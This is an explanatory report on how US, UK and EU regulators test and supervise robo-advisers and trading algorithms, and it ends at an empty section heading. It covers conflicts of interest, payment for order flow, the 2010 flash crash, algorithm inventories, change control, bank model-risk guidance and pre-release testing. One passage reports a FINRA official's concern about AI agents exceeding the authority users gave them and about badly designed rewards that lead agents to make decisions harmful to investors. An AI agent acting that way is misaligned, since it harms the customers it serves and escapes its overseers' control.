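# How financial regulators test and supervise automated advisers and trading algorithms, and what that implies for AI agents acting for consumers

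## Automated advice and trading, and who supervises them

An automated adviser, or robo-adviser, uses software to recommend or manage investments, with little or no human advice. A trading algorithm is a program that decides at least one feature of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size. Since about 2010, regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have required firms to test such programs, document them, limit what they can do and switch them off when they fail. Regulators have also had to deal with programs that work as designed but earn the firm money at the customer's expense.

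AI agents raise both problems again. These are systems that run on an AI model and plan and take actions, such as placing orders, towards a goal a person has set. A consumer usually gets an agent from a deployer, the firm that offers an automated system to customers, whether or not it built the system. The deployer may earn more from one choice than from another. Whether the older supervisory methods can handle that depends on their details, starting with who gets paid for what.

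### A customer's money

A customer of an automated adviser starts by filling in an online questionnaire. According to the *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, the questions usually cover financial goals, investment horizon, income and other assets, and risk tolerance. The software typically converts the answers into a risk score and uses it to choose a portfolio, often one of a few ready-made mixes. Many services build these mixes from exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares or bonds and trade on an exchange like a single share.

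Suppose the score leads to a target of 60% shares and 40% bonds, so a $20,000 account holds $12,000 in shares and $8,000 in bonds. If the shares then rise by 20% and the bonds don't change, the shares are worth $14,400 and make up about 64% of the account. The software rebalances to the target by selling $960 of shares and buying bonds with the proceeds. In a taxable account, that sale can be taxed, so the choice of how often to rebalance can cost the investor money.

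All of this depends on the questionnaire. The SEC warns that some services consider only limited information about a customer, and it suggests asking whether a service takes account of high-interest card debt. A customer with a large card balance might do better to pay it off than to invest, but a service that never asks about debt cannot identify this. The Massachusetts securities regulator also warns, in the Secretary of the Commonwealth's *Robo Adviser*, that questionnaires may miss parts of a customer's finances.

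The adviser commonly charges a percentage of the money in the account. At 0.25% a year (the percentages here are illustrative), a customer with $20,000 pays $50. The managers of the ETFs take their own fee from inside the funds, say 0.10%, or $20. A broker carries out the trades, and it may belong to the same group as the adviser. Suppose the group also runs a nearly identical set of ETFs that charge 0.30%. If the software picks those, the customer pays $60 in fund fees instead of $20, and the group collects all of it. The customer may see nothing wrong on the screen, but the firm has a conflict of interest because it gains from a choice that is worse for its customer.

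### An order's route to market

To carry out the purchase, the adviser needs a broker-dealer, a firm that trades securities for customers (as a broker) or for its own account (as a dealer). The SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013) explains that people who trade online have no direct connection to the exchange, though many assume they do. The order goes to the broker, which can send it to an exchange, to an electronic network that matches buyers and sellers, or to a market maker, which is a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at publicly quoted prices. The broker can also fill the order from its own inventory.

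A market maker earns money from the spread, the gap between the price it buys at and the higher price it sells at. It can give part of the spread back to the customer. In the SEC's example, a customer sells 500 shares when the public quote is $20, and the broker finds a buyer at $20.05. The customer receives $10,025, which is $25 more than at the quoted price. The industry calls this price improvement.

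The market maker can also give part of the gap to the broker in return for sending it customers' orders, which is called payment for order flow. Market makers want these orders because private investors as a group rarely know something the market maker doesn't. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Broker-Dealers and Payment for Order Flow* (2021), market makers need not fear a wave of selling from these investors just before bad news. The payment on each trade is tiny, but the twelve largest US brokerages took in $3.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Payment for Order Flow (PFOF) and Broker-Dealer Regulation* (2024). The trading app Robinhood alone collected $974 million, about half its revenue. In 2022 brokers sent more than 90% of private investors' immediately executable share orders to six market makers known as wholesalers, which mostly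 fill the orders in house.

The customer pays no commission, and the wholesaler earns the spread and shares part of it with the broker and the customer. Any money that goes to the broker could have gone to the customer instead. Researchers disagree about whether the customer loses overall. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 study in which researchers placed 85,000 simultaneous orders with five brokers and found no apparent harm to prices. It also cites an SEC estimate that forcing wholesalers to compete for each order would save private investors $1.5 billion a year, though several commenters disputed that estimate. Commissions fell from about $40 a trade in the 1990s to nothing, and hidden costs are probably smaller than the old commissions.

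Brokers' incentive to steer customers towards options may be a bigger worry than how they route orders. Options are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. *Payment for Order Flow and the Retail Trading Experience* (Ernst and Spatt, 2023) reports that two-thirds of payment for order flow comes from options, where the rates are much higher. A broker therefore earns much more when its customers trade options than when they trade shares. An app that nudges people towards options would raise the firm's income even if every order went to the best available market maker.

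Brokers route large orders differently. A fund that wants to sell 200,000 shares would push the price down if it offered them all at once, so its broker gives the order to a trading algorithm, which sends small pieces to one or more exchanges over minutes or hours. The fund pays the broker a commission, the broker pays exchange fees, and whoever buys the shares hopes to earn the spread.

EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly. The definition covers any trade in which software sets any parameter of the order, even if a human intervenes, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site. It excludes software that only chooses the venue, which is awkward because that choice is what a wholesaler pays for. A regulator who wants to act against a router that favours whoever pays most has to rely on the firm's duties to its customers instead.

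### What the firm owes the customer

Those duties depend on what kind of firm it is. In US law, an investment adviser is a person or firm that gives advice about securities for pay. It owes its clients a fiduciary duty, which means it must act with care and put the client's interest before its own. The SEC (2019) restated this duty in a formal interpretation. The duty rests on two short provisions of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, according to *Deciphering the SEC's Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers*, a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The care part of the duty concerns the quality of the advice. The loyalty part requires an adviser to eliminate its conflicts of interest or disclose them fully and fairly, as FindKnowDo (2019) summarizes it. The adviser with the 0.30% funds may therefore be able to keep using them, provided that it discloses the conflict plainly enough and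 the advice still serves its clients' interest.

Broker-dealers work under a different standard, Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC issued on the same day in June 2019. According to Mondaq's *Applying the SEC Investment Adviser Conduct Standards to Private Funds*, it applies to broker-dealers who recommend securities to retail clients. They may not put their own interest ahead of the customer's when making a recommendation. The rule covers only recommendations, so it does not protect a customer who opens an app and buys a share unprompted.

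The broker still owes that customer the duty of best execution, which requires it to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available. But the broker may judge execution across all its customers' orders together and review its choice of venues periodically, so a single bad price is weak evidence that it breached the duty.

In the UK, by contrast, the Consumer Duty has required financial firms since July 2023 to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It covers a product's design and price, how the firm explains it and the support customers receive afterwards, and it applies even if the firm makes no recommendation. A British broker whose app steered people into expensive trades could therefore breach the duty without having advised anyone, whereas in the US the first question would be whether the steering counted as a recommendation.

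### The supervisors

| Where | Body | What it supervises |
|---|---|---|
| US | SEC | Larger investment advisers, broker-dealers, stock exchanges |
| US | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Broker-dealers, which must join it; a private body under SEC oversight |
| US | Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures and many other derivatives |
| US | Federal Reserve and other bank regulators | Banks, including the models they rely on |
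| US | State securities regulators | Smaller investment advisers |
| UK | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | How firms treat customers and behave in markets |
| UK | Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England | Financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms |
| EU | National authorities | Firms, day to day |
| EU | European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) | Consistency among the national authorities |

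An ordinary business can fall under more than one supervisor. An automated adviser with its own brokerage arm answers to the SEC for the advice and to both the SEC and FINRA for the trades. A British bank that trades by algorithm has to satisfy both the FCA and the PRA, which has its own supervisory statement on algorithmic trading, SS5/18, according to Grant Thornton's *Firms urged to act as FCA review reveals shortfalls in algo trading*. In the EU, ESMA (2026) published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading in February because national supervisors had diverged on matters such as testing and outsourcing. National authorities then pass such material on, as the Central Bank of Ireland did in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

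Supervisors have four main tools. A rule binds every firm within its scope, but it is slow. Even after the SEC's commissioners have voted, firms may have months to comply. In an examination, staff request documents from a single firm, question its people and tell it what to fix. Outsiders seldom learn the result.

A review across several firms falls between the two. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA picked ten firms that trade with their own money, read each one's latest self-assessment and supporting evidence, then requested data and held meetings on the points that needed a closer look. It gave every firm individual feedback and required some to attest that they would make progress. It published the general findings without naming any firm or creating new requirements. Such a review is good evidence that a weakness exists among supervised firms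 but poor evidence of how common it is, because the ten firms were not chosen at random and the FCA mostly reports its findings as "some firms" or "most firms".

The fourth instrument is the enforcement order, which names the firm, describes the failure and imposes a penalty. It is by far the most detailed public record of what goes wrong inside these systems, so its reliability is worth examining.

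### What a settled order can prove

Most US orders of this kind are settled orders, in which the regulator publishes its findings and a penalty and the firm accepts them, usually without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the process. After an investigation, the firm signs an offer of settlement. If the commissioners accept it, they issue an order that contains its terms. (In a court case, the firm signs a consent and a judge enters the judgment.) The firm avoids the cost and risk of a trial. The SEC gets a quick and certain result but gives up the chance to have the facts established in litigation.

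The findings are therefore the investigators' account, untested by cross-examination. They are still much more reliable than rumour, because the SEC brings a case only after concluding that its investigation points to a violation, and it knows it may have to prove the case if settlement talks fail. The firm's lawyers also normally see the text before publication. Details such as the date of a software change or the number of accounts affected are therefore unlikely to be badly wrong.

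The firm's silence afterwards does much less to confirm the SEC's findings than it seems to. From 1972 the SEC would settle a case with a penalty only if the other side promised not to deny the allegations in public, so a firm that kept quiet may simply have been keeping its promise. The SEC dropped this policy in May 2026 and said it would no longer enforce the old promises. It also knew of no case it had ever reopened because someone broke one. Firms can still settle without admitting the allegations, and they can now deny the findings with little risk, so a denial is weak evidence too.

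A settled order proves what the regulator alleged, which rule it applied and what the firm agreed to pay. It is also fairly strong evidence of how a failure happened. It does not show that a court would have agreed with the regulator's reading of the law, and it is almost no guide to how often such failures happen, because regulators choose which cases to bring. British practice differs somewhat because a firm that settles with the FCA normally accepts the facts in the published notice.

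### From the flash crash to AI agents

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 did more than any other event to put trading algorithms on regulators' agenda. At 2:32 p.m. that day, a US mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm's only instruction on pace was to target 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the official account by CFTC and SEC staff quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010).

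This rule is risky because volume rises in a panic. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If frightened or very fast traders push the volume to 80,000, it sells 7,200, whatever has happened to the price. During the crash, volume per minute ran at nearly eight times its earlier level. In thirteen minutes the program sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini fell 5.1%. Standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts that morning to about 1,000 by 2:45, according to Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC official who worked on the investigation. The exchange's systems then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the price began to recover. More than 20,000 trades in individual shares, many of them for private investors, went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes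 before.

Accounts of the crash describe other contributors besides the one selling program. Berman points out that the program sold about half of its 75,000 contracts after 2:45, when the price was already rising. In his account, the large order changed how everyone else behaved, and many firms' own systems then hit their limits and withdrew at different moments. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, firms that trade by computer at extreme speed, did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price. (The official account drew partly on an early version of their analysis, so the two are not fully independent.) In none of these accounts does the crash depend on a bug in the selling program. The program followed its user's instructions, which included no limit on price or time.

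Regulators responded first with trading halts for single shares that moved 10% in five minutes. The SEC's staff had needed three months to reconstruct the day, mostly because every exchange kept its data in its own format, and Berman cited this delay to argue for a single audit trail of all orders. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the market access rule, which stopped brokers from letting customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without the broker's checks (SEC, 2010). The EU followed in 2017 with RTS 6, its detailed rules on how investment firms organise algorithmic trading. The UK kept these rules after Brexit, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys.

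Automated advice had no crash of its own, and its supervision developed more quietly. In March 2016 FINRA published a report on digital advice that covered the supervision of algorithms, customer profiling, conflicts of interest in portfolios, rebalancing and staff training. In February 2017 the SEC issued staff guidance on disclosure, suitability and compliance. Morgan Lewis' *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers' Disclosure, Suitability, and Compliance Obligations* reports that the guidance treated robo-advisers as fiduciaries, like any other adviser. Both documents applied existing duties to automated advice and made no new law.

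FINRA has so far taken the same position on AI agents. Ruppert, writing as a senior FINRA official, reports in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that brokerages are starting to explore agents that analyse markets, devise strategies and execute trades, and he repeats that FINRA's existing rules apply whatever the technology. The risks he lists include agents that exceed the authority their user gave them and agents whose badly designed rewards lead them to make decisions that hurt investors. He is describing agents that firms use in their own business. By 2026 the question had also come up for agents that act for retail customers, where the customer who sets the goal and the firm that supplies the agent may want different things.

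## Assigning responsibility and recording what each system does

A firm has to know which algorithms it runs before it can test, limit or stop them. According to the blog My Daily Meets (2018), the PRA reviewed British firms between November 2014 and March 2017 and found that some had governance frameworks that did not adequately cover all their algorithmic trading. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) suggests how firms miss some of their algorithms. They adopt a general definition and search quickly, so they find the algorithms in parts of the business that have long used them but overlook desks that use them only occasionally.

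### The inventory

In Britain, the FCA and the PRA both expect a firm to keep a single inventory of its algorithms. The FCA wants it to cover objectives, development procedures, testing, owners, users and risk controls. The PRA's supervisory statement SS5/18 adds each algorithm's status, the dates on which the firm approved and retired it, the scope of that approval (by region, asset class or desk, for example) and any restrictions. The PRA expects firms to review these records at least once a year and hand them over on request. The FCA can require a firm to describe its algorithmic trading strategies within 14 days.

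An entry for an invented algorithm at an invented London broker might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Tern, version 4 |
| Purpose | Buys or sells large client orders in small pieces over a day, to limit the effect on the price |
| Intended behaviour | Trades 8% of the volume of the previous five minutes; pauses if the price moves 2% from where it began |
| Components | Scheduler, built in house; volume forecast, bought from a supplier |
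| Owner | Head of electronic trading |
| Approved operators | Four named traders on the London shares desk |
| Markets | Shares of the 350 largest UK companies, on two named exchanges |
| Restrictions | Client orders only; no trading in the closing auction |
| Limits | £200,000 for each order sent to an exchange; £5 million for each client order |
| Kill switch (cancels all unexecuted orders and prevents new ones) | The four operators and the duty risk officer |
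| Status | In use since 3 March 2025 |
| Last material change | 12 January 2026: second exchange added, retested, approved by the owner and the head of risk |
| Documents | Links to the design, test results and validation report |
| Next review | By 12 January 2027 |

The owner is responsible for Tern's design and upkeep, and the operators are allowed to run it. If an exchange calls about a burst of strange orders at 3:10 p.m., the broker can look up who could have sent them and who can stop them. If a fifth trader launched Tern, that is a breach, and nobody could have detected it from prices alone.

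An examiner can also compare the inventory with the firm's order records, provided they identify the algorithm behind each order. If a month of records contains 43 algorithm identifiers and the inventory has 40 entries, at least three algorithms have traded without an entry and possibly without approval. The comparison is quick and doesn't require reading any code.

A good entry can also reveal a weak design. The program that sold the E-mini contracts in May 2010 had no price limit. If its entry had stated whether a price limit was required, a reader could have seen that risk beforehand.

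The PRA also expects the board or its risk committee to approve the framework for overseeing algorithmic trading, which should assign an owner to the inventory and another to the kill switch. According to Mondaq's *UK financial regulators respond to the rise of the robots*, firms must identify the senior manager responsible for algorithmic trading and include the role in that person's formal statement of responsibilities. The PRA's *Algorithmic trading* extends these expectations to products outside ordinary securities regulation, such as currencies traded for immediate delivery.

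The FCA's list doesn't include what the firm earns from an algorithm's choices. An adviser could keep a complete entry for software that always picks the adviser's own group's funds, charging 0.30%, over similar funds charging 0.10%. An examiner reading the entry would learn about the software's purpose, owner and limits, but not about the conflict of interest.

### What belongs on the list

ESMA's February 2026 briefing deals with firms that define an algorithm so narrowly that they leave systems off the list. ESMA explains that a system counts under the EU's definition even if a trader must approve each order. If software proposes to buy 5,000 shares at up to £4.10 and a trader clicks "yes", the software counts because it has set the quantity and the price. If it only flags that the share looks cheap, and the trader decides the quantity and price and places the order by hand, it falls outside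 the definition.

ESMA's examples of algorithmic trading include software that decides to rebalance a portfolio under preset rules, as automated advisers do. It is less clear whether the adviser must then comply with RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules on algorithmic trading. The law firm CMS points out that those rules concern orders sent to trading venues, and many asset managers have no direct connection to a venue. ESMA says that when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is responsible for compliance. CMS doubts that this would work in practice and wonders whether ESMA meant only outsourced trading. An asset manager and its broker would be wise to agree in their contract who does the testing.

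Firms also have to decide how many entries to make. A firm that runs the same market-making logic in 300 shares on four exchanges could record it as one strategy or as 1,200. A single entry may hide differences in behaviour, but 1,200 are too many for anyone to read. ESMA defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a defined trading objective and produces behaviour that a supervisor can observe, test and tell apart from other behaviour. Firms still have to use judgement in applying this definition, but 1,200 entries with the same objective and behaviour would be hard to justify.

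### Which changes are material

An algorithm that passed its tests in March may be a different algorithm by September. RTS 6 therefore requires a firm to test again after a material change, which ESMA describes as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. The firm has to record the time of each such change and who approved it. ESMA recommends that firms consider a new test when they change any of the following:

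- the rules that decide price, timing or quantity
- the types of order used, or how the algorithm splits and routes them
- the products or exchanges in which it trades
- risk limits, alerts or the kill switch
- suppliers, data feeds or connections to the market
- a machine-learning component, including by retraining it

A firm still has to decide for itself which changes count as material. If it includes every correction to a label on a screen, developers will wait days for approvals and will be tempted not to report small changes. Risky changes will go live untested if the threshold is too high. Some firms in the FCA's 2025 review avoided part of the problem by having a senior manager approve every change. Some checked past changes for any that staff had wrongly classed as minor, which seems a better use of a senior manager's time at a firm that makes many changes a week.

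Small changes can also add up. Tern trades 8% of recent volume, and its broker might treat any change of more than 10% in that pace as material. If a developer raises the pace each month by 5% of its current value, it reaches 8.4%, then 8.82%, and about 10.7% after six months. The algorithm then trades about a third faster than the version the broker tested, although no single change crossed the threshold. ESMA warns firms about this kind of accumulation. The broker can detect it by comparing each new version with the last one it tested. The second increase would then trigger a test, because 8.82% is 10.25% above 8%.

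A model that retrains after every trading day changes about 250 times a year, too often for any committee to study each version. The firm therefore needs automatic tests and a limit on how far the model's output may move before a person reviews it, though ESMA doesn't specify a figure for that limit.

### Algorithms from a supplier

Tern's volume forecast comes from an outside supplier, which may understand it much better than the broker does. ESMA nonetheless holds that a firm using a third party's algorithm remains "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules, even if the supplier is based outside the EU and has no EU authorisation. According to CMS, unregulated companies increasingly build trading algorithms and sell them to regulated firms. Without this rule, a growing part of the market could have nobody answerable to a supervisor.

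To meet this responsibility, the firm must understand how the algorithm was designed and tested and have access to its test documents, data and records. It must also be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent or help, so it needs a switch of its own, such as one that disconnects the supplier's software from the exchange.

If a firm cannot meet a technical requirement because it doesn't control the system, ESMA allows it to rely on a contractual commitment from the supplier to do so. The firm remains responsible if the supplier breaks that commitment. This gives the firm a strong reason to check the supplier's compliance, but a small broker may have little power to make a large supplier share its records. The FCA found in 2025 that some firms using third-party algorithms had a poor technical understanding of how the suppliers had developed them.

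### What the FCA found in 2018 and 2025

RTS 6 requires each firm to assess its own compliance every year and produce a validation report. The FCA centred its 2025 review on these documents. Before requesting data and meeting the firms, its staff checked whether each firm had addressed every part of RTS 6, how good the self-assessment was and whether the evidence supported the firm's conclusions. The sample included large, medium-sized and small firms.

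This design suits a supervisor with limited staff because the firms do the first round of work. Its weakness is that it starts from the firm's own account. The supervisor can easily see when a firm leaves something out, and some firms had omitted entire subjects, such as IT outsourcing and the training of compliance staff. False statements are harder to catch unless the data or the meetings contradict them.

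Firms' inventories of their algorithms improved markedly between the FCA's two reviews. In 2018 the FCA described some firms that had no suitable process for identifying their algorithms and some that could offer only "generic high-level descriptions" of them. By 2025 most firms had complete inventories with the key details of each algorithm, although some entries did not name the people approved to operate it. Firms in 2018 also had difficulty showing what counted as a material change, but by 2025 most had a clear and consistent definition. The remaining firms had not written their definition down clearly, or gave their boards no information about which algorithms had gone live. Some had out-of-date policies or couldn't say clearly who was accountable for what.

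Part of that improvement may come from the choice of firms. The 2018 report drew on several reviews that the FCA carried out before the current rules took effect in January 2018, and those reviews included investment banks and investment managers. All ten firms in the 2025 review traded with their own money. Firms whose main business is algorithmic trading are more likely to know what algorithms they own than a bank with hundreds of desks, so the 2025 results are weak evidence of how much the banks have improved.

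RTS 6 requires compliance staff, who are supposed to question the traders, to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. At some firms in 2025, they knew enough to challenge developers on how an algorithm would behave in the market. The FCA's more worrying finding was that weaker technical knowledge at other firms limited their ability to challenge anything. A compliance officer who can't follow the explanation of a change will probably approve it anyway. The FCA also found that some compliance teams took little part in the key decisions.

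Machine learning makes this worse. ESMA infers from the same requirement that algorithms should be explainable and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. CMS notes that many AI tools may not meet that standard. ESMA doesn't forbid these tools, and it leaves national supervisors to judge how well a firm's annual self-assessment deals with AI.

### How banks check their models

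Banks have for years kept comparable records on the models they use to decide who gets a loan, detect fraud and calculate how much capital they need. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. It called for an inventory of models, documentation that a person unfamiliar with a model could follow, and validation by people who had not built the model and had no stake in its approval. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

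The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The basic method is the same. Validators examine whether the model's design and assumptions make sense. The bank monitors the model as customers and markets change, and compares its predictions with what happened, a comparison the agencies call outcomes analysis.

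For example, a model might predict that 200 of 10,000 new loans (2%) will default within a year. If defaults are independent, chance alone would usually produce between about 172 and 228. If 290 borrowers default, something is wrong, and the validator has to find out what. The model may have underestimated the risk of lending to one group of borrowers, or a large employer may have closed. Depending on the cause, the bank can recalibrate the model, rebuild it or manually adjust its output.

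The agencies also keep the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it and enough standing to get it fixed. The compliance staff the FCA criticised in 2025 lacked that expertise. A bank can still check a bought-in model, even if the supplier withholds its code and data, by recording the model's predictions and comparing them with outcomes.

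Outcomes analysis compares a model's predictions with actual results and measures the model against the bank's objectives. The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from a model. A model that predicts which customers will accept an expensive product could pass every validation because its predictions are accurate.

### What changed in 2026

SR 26-2 is much weaker than SR 11-7 as a tool for supervisors. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, said banks should maintain an inventory of their models, while SR 26-2, issued in 2026, says that doing so is "common industry practice". The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and its definition of a model now covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it.

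The agencies also state that supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow the guidance. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, saying that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or behave unsafely. An examiner who finds no inventory must therefore connect its absence to a larger problem before objecting.

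SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents because, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". In October 2025, six months before the agencies excluded these models, the Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025) argued that the principles of the existing guidance should apply to AI and asked regulators to clarify how. The agencies said that a bank's own risk management should determine suitable controls for whatever SR 26-2 leaves out. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that this left bankers to decide for themselves how to handle agents.

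Meanwhile, The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that US regulators were stepping up their questions to banks about AI. The agencies had announced a formal request for information on generative AI and agents but had not yet issued it by July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that their examiners may use for AI.

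The OCC then filled much of the gap for national banks. On 4 November 2026 it published a framework for its examiners on "Super Intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, following an executive order. The OCC (2026) describes the framework as more applicable to generative AI and agents than to the models under SR 26-2. It suggests that banks scale their controls to the consequences of a failure and to how much an agent can do by itself, more than to its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This improves on SR 26-2, whose definition of a model could leave out the simple agent because it isn't based on statistical theory.

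The records the OCC suggests resemble the entry for Tern, with additions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), before a bank deploys an agent, and again after a material change, it may document what the agent is for and not for, which people or systems, including other agents, may call on it, which data and systems it may reach, what actions it may take, and when a person must review or suspend it. Written limits matter because an agent that can browse, send messages and pay can do far more than its purpose requires, whereas Tern can only buy and sell shares. However, the framework uses "may" throughout and creates no enforceable requirements. It applies only to banks that the OCC supervises, so it does not cover a shopping or trading agent from a technology company.

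In Britain, SS5/18 has hardly changed, and the October 2025 version still has governance and inventory paragraphs from June 2018. The PRA's separate statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks and other large firms approved to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. As issued, it made no exception for generative AI, and its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, which could include text. A large British bank therefore has a formal expectation to work from, while an American bank of the same size has an examiners' framework that offers suggestions.

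### The complaint about paperwork

Firms have objected to this kind of record-keeping from the start. The law firm's 2018 article on Mondaq argued that the FCA and PRA were going beyond the EU's minimum requirements, and gave the single comprehensive inventory as its first example. Similar objections came up at a meeting of banks, asset managers, insurers and technology firms in March 2026. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), many participants wanted flexible rules focused on outcomes, and some asked for updated expectations on how to validate generative AI and when a human must approve an agent's actions.

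A firm can write an excellent policy and ignore it, or do good work without a written policy. The FCA's 2025 review found firms that tested their algorithms but had no formal written procedures for doing so. The FCA also found out-of-date policies that year. Keeping records current takes time that staff could otherwise spend checking whether an algorithm is behaving oddly.

Even so, the records exposed problems that supervisors would have struggled to find in market data. The FCA could tell that some firms had not considered outsourcing because their self-assessments left it out, and that some had not settled who may operate an algorithm because the entry for this contained no names. Neither of the FCA's reviews establishes how many failures the records prevented, or whether firms with better inventories lost less money.

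The case for an inventory is therefore strongest for entries that someone outside the trading desk can easily check against the facts, such as algorithm identifiers in order records or the names of people with access to the kill switch. It is weakest for long descriptions of intended behaviour, because an examiner can confirm that a description exists, but somebody has to run the algorithm to find out whether it is true.

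## Testing a trading algorithm before release

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires firms to test an algorithm outside the live market before they release it and again before any substantial update. The tests must show that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it complies with RTS 6 and the exchange's rules. They must also show that it keeps working in a stressed market and that the firm can switch it off there if necessary. A person designated by senior management then authorises the release.

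The tests on this list are meant to protect the market from faulty software, and none of them concerns the customer. An algorithm that sends every trade through the firm's own affiliate could therefore pass them all. RTS 6 also exempts software that only decides what to buy or sell, as long as people then execute the orders by hand. A firm whose automated adviser works this way can skip all the tests, but it must still check the quality of the advice separately.

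### Conformance with the exchange

A conformance test checks that the algorithm and the exchange's system communicate correctly. The firm has to verify that the algorithm interacts as intended with the exchange's matching logic (the rules that pair buy and sell orders) and that it processes the exchange's data properly.

Suppose Tern, the invented broker's order-splitting algorithm, sends an order for 500 shares, and the exchange fills 300 of them at once. Tern should record 300 shares bought and 200 outstanding. If it treats the partial fill as a rejection, it will send the whole order again, and the client could end up with 1,000 shares if both orders fill completely. A conformance test should expose this fault quickly. It won't expose a bad trading rule, because an algorithm can pass by sending correctly formatted messages even if it buys at absurd prices.

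The firm must also repeat the test when the exchange makes a material change to its own systems, even if the firm has changed nothing. In its 2025 review, the FCA found that most firms did the required conformance tests, and some did many more. Others had poorly defined procedures, which sometimes led to poor records. Some firms pointed out that the procedures differ a lot between exchanges, so the test an algorithm passed at one exchange may be much easier than the test at another.

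### Invented scenarios and replayed data

The firm needs a simulated market to find out how an algorithm trades. RTS 6 requires the firm to keep this market separate from its live systems. The firm can build its own or use one from an exchange, a broker or a software vendor.

One way to test an algorithm is to invent market conditions. A tester could check Tern's 2% price pause by raising volume from 50,000 to 400,000 shares per five minutes while the price falls by 5%. If the pause failed, Tern, which sells 8% of volume, would increase its next sale from 4,000 shares to 32,000. In a harder scenario, the price falls by 1.9% and stays there while volume surges. Tern would then keep selling at the higher rate, as designed, and the broker would have to decide whether it wants that. Invented scenarios can cover events that have never happened, but only if someone at the firm has thought of them.

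The other approach is to replay data recorded on a day of market stress. Recordings contain odd combinations of events that few testers would invent. Some firms in the FCA's review chose periods of high stress, and some quickly added new ones as they occurred. Others used theoretical scenarios, or a mix of historical and theoretical ones.

Replayed data have a basic flaw, however. The recorded market can't react to the algorithm under test, because the algorithm wasn't there on the day. A simple model of price impact shows how much this can matter. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, use two equations for the effect of selling. Without the random price movements, and with one seller, they are:

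- price received = last price − 0.002 × quantity sold
- next price = last price − 0.001 × quantity sold

Suppose the price starts at $10 and an algorithm has 100 units to sell. If it sells them all at once, it receives $9.80 for each, or $980 in total. If it sells ten units in each of ten periods, it receives $9.98 each for the first ten and $9.89 each for the last ten, for a total of $993.50, which is $13.50 more. But if the algorithm is tested on a recording in which the price stayed at $10 throughout, both methods bring in $1,000. The test makes selling all at once look as good as selling gradually, and it may even look better because it finishes sooner.

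A tester can add price impact to the replay with equations like these, but the result then depends on numbers that the firm probably estimated in ordinary markets. If each unit sold pushed the price down five times as far in a panic, selling everything at once would bring in $900. Other traders also withdraw, as they did in the flash crash, and a recording can't show how many more would have withdrawn if another large seller had been in the market.

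The FCA found that some firms' simulations lacked sophistication or didn't appear to cover a wide range of scenarios. Firms that used third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests. The FCA reported this as an observation rather than a weakness, which is surprising because RTS 6 clearly leaves responsibility with the firm. Even a vendor that tests its product thoroughly may know nothing about the other algorithms a customer runs alongside it.

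Some firms also focused on whether an algorithm would run properly and left most of the work on misconduct to surveillance after trading. Under RTS 6, surveillance systems should generate their alerts by the following day, so an algorithm could mislead other traders for a whole session before anyone checked its trades. Testers could catch some misconduct earlier by using simulations. For example, if an algorithm places large buy orders whenever it has shares to sell and then cancels 98% of them within a second, a tester can count the cancellations before the algorithm misleads anyone.

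### Twice the busiest moment

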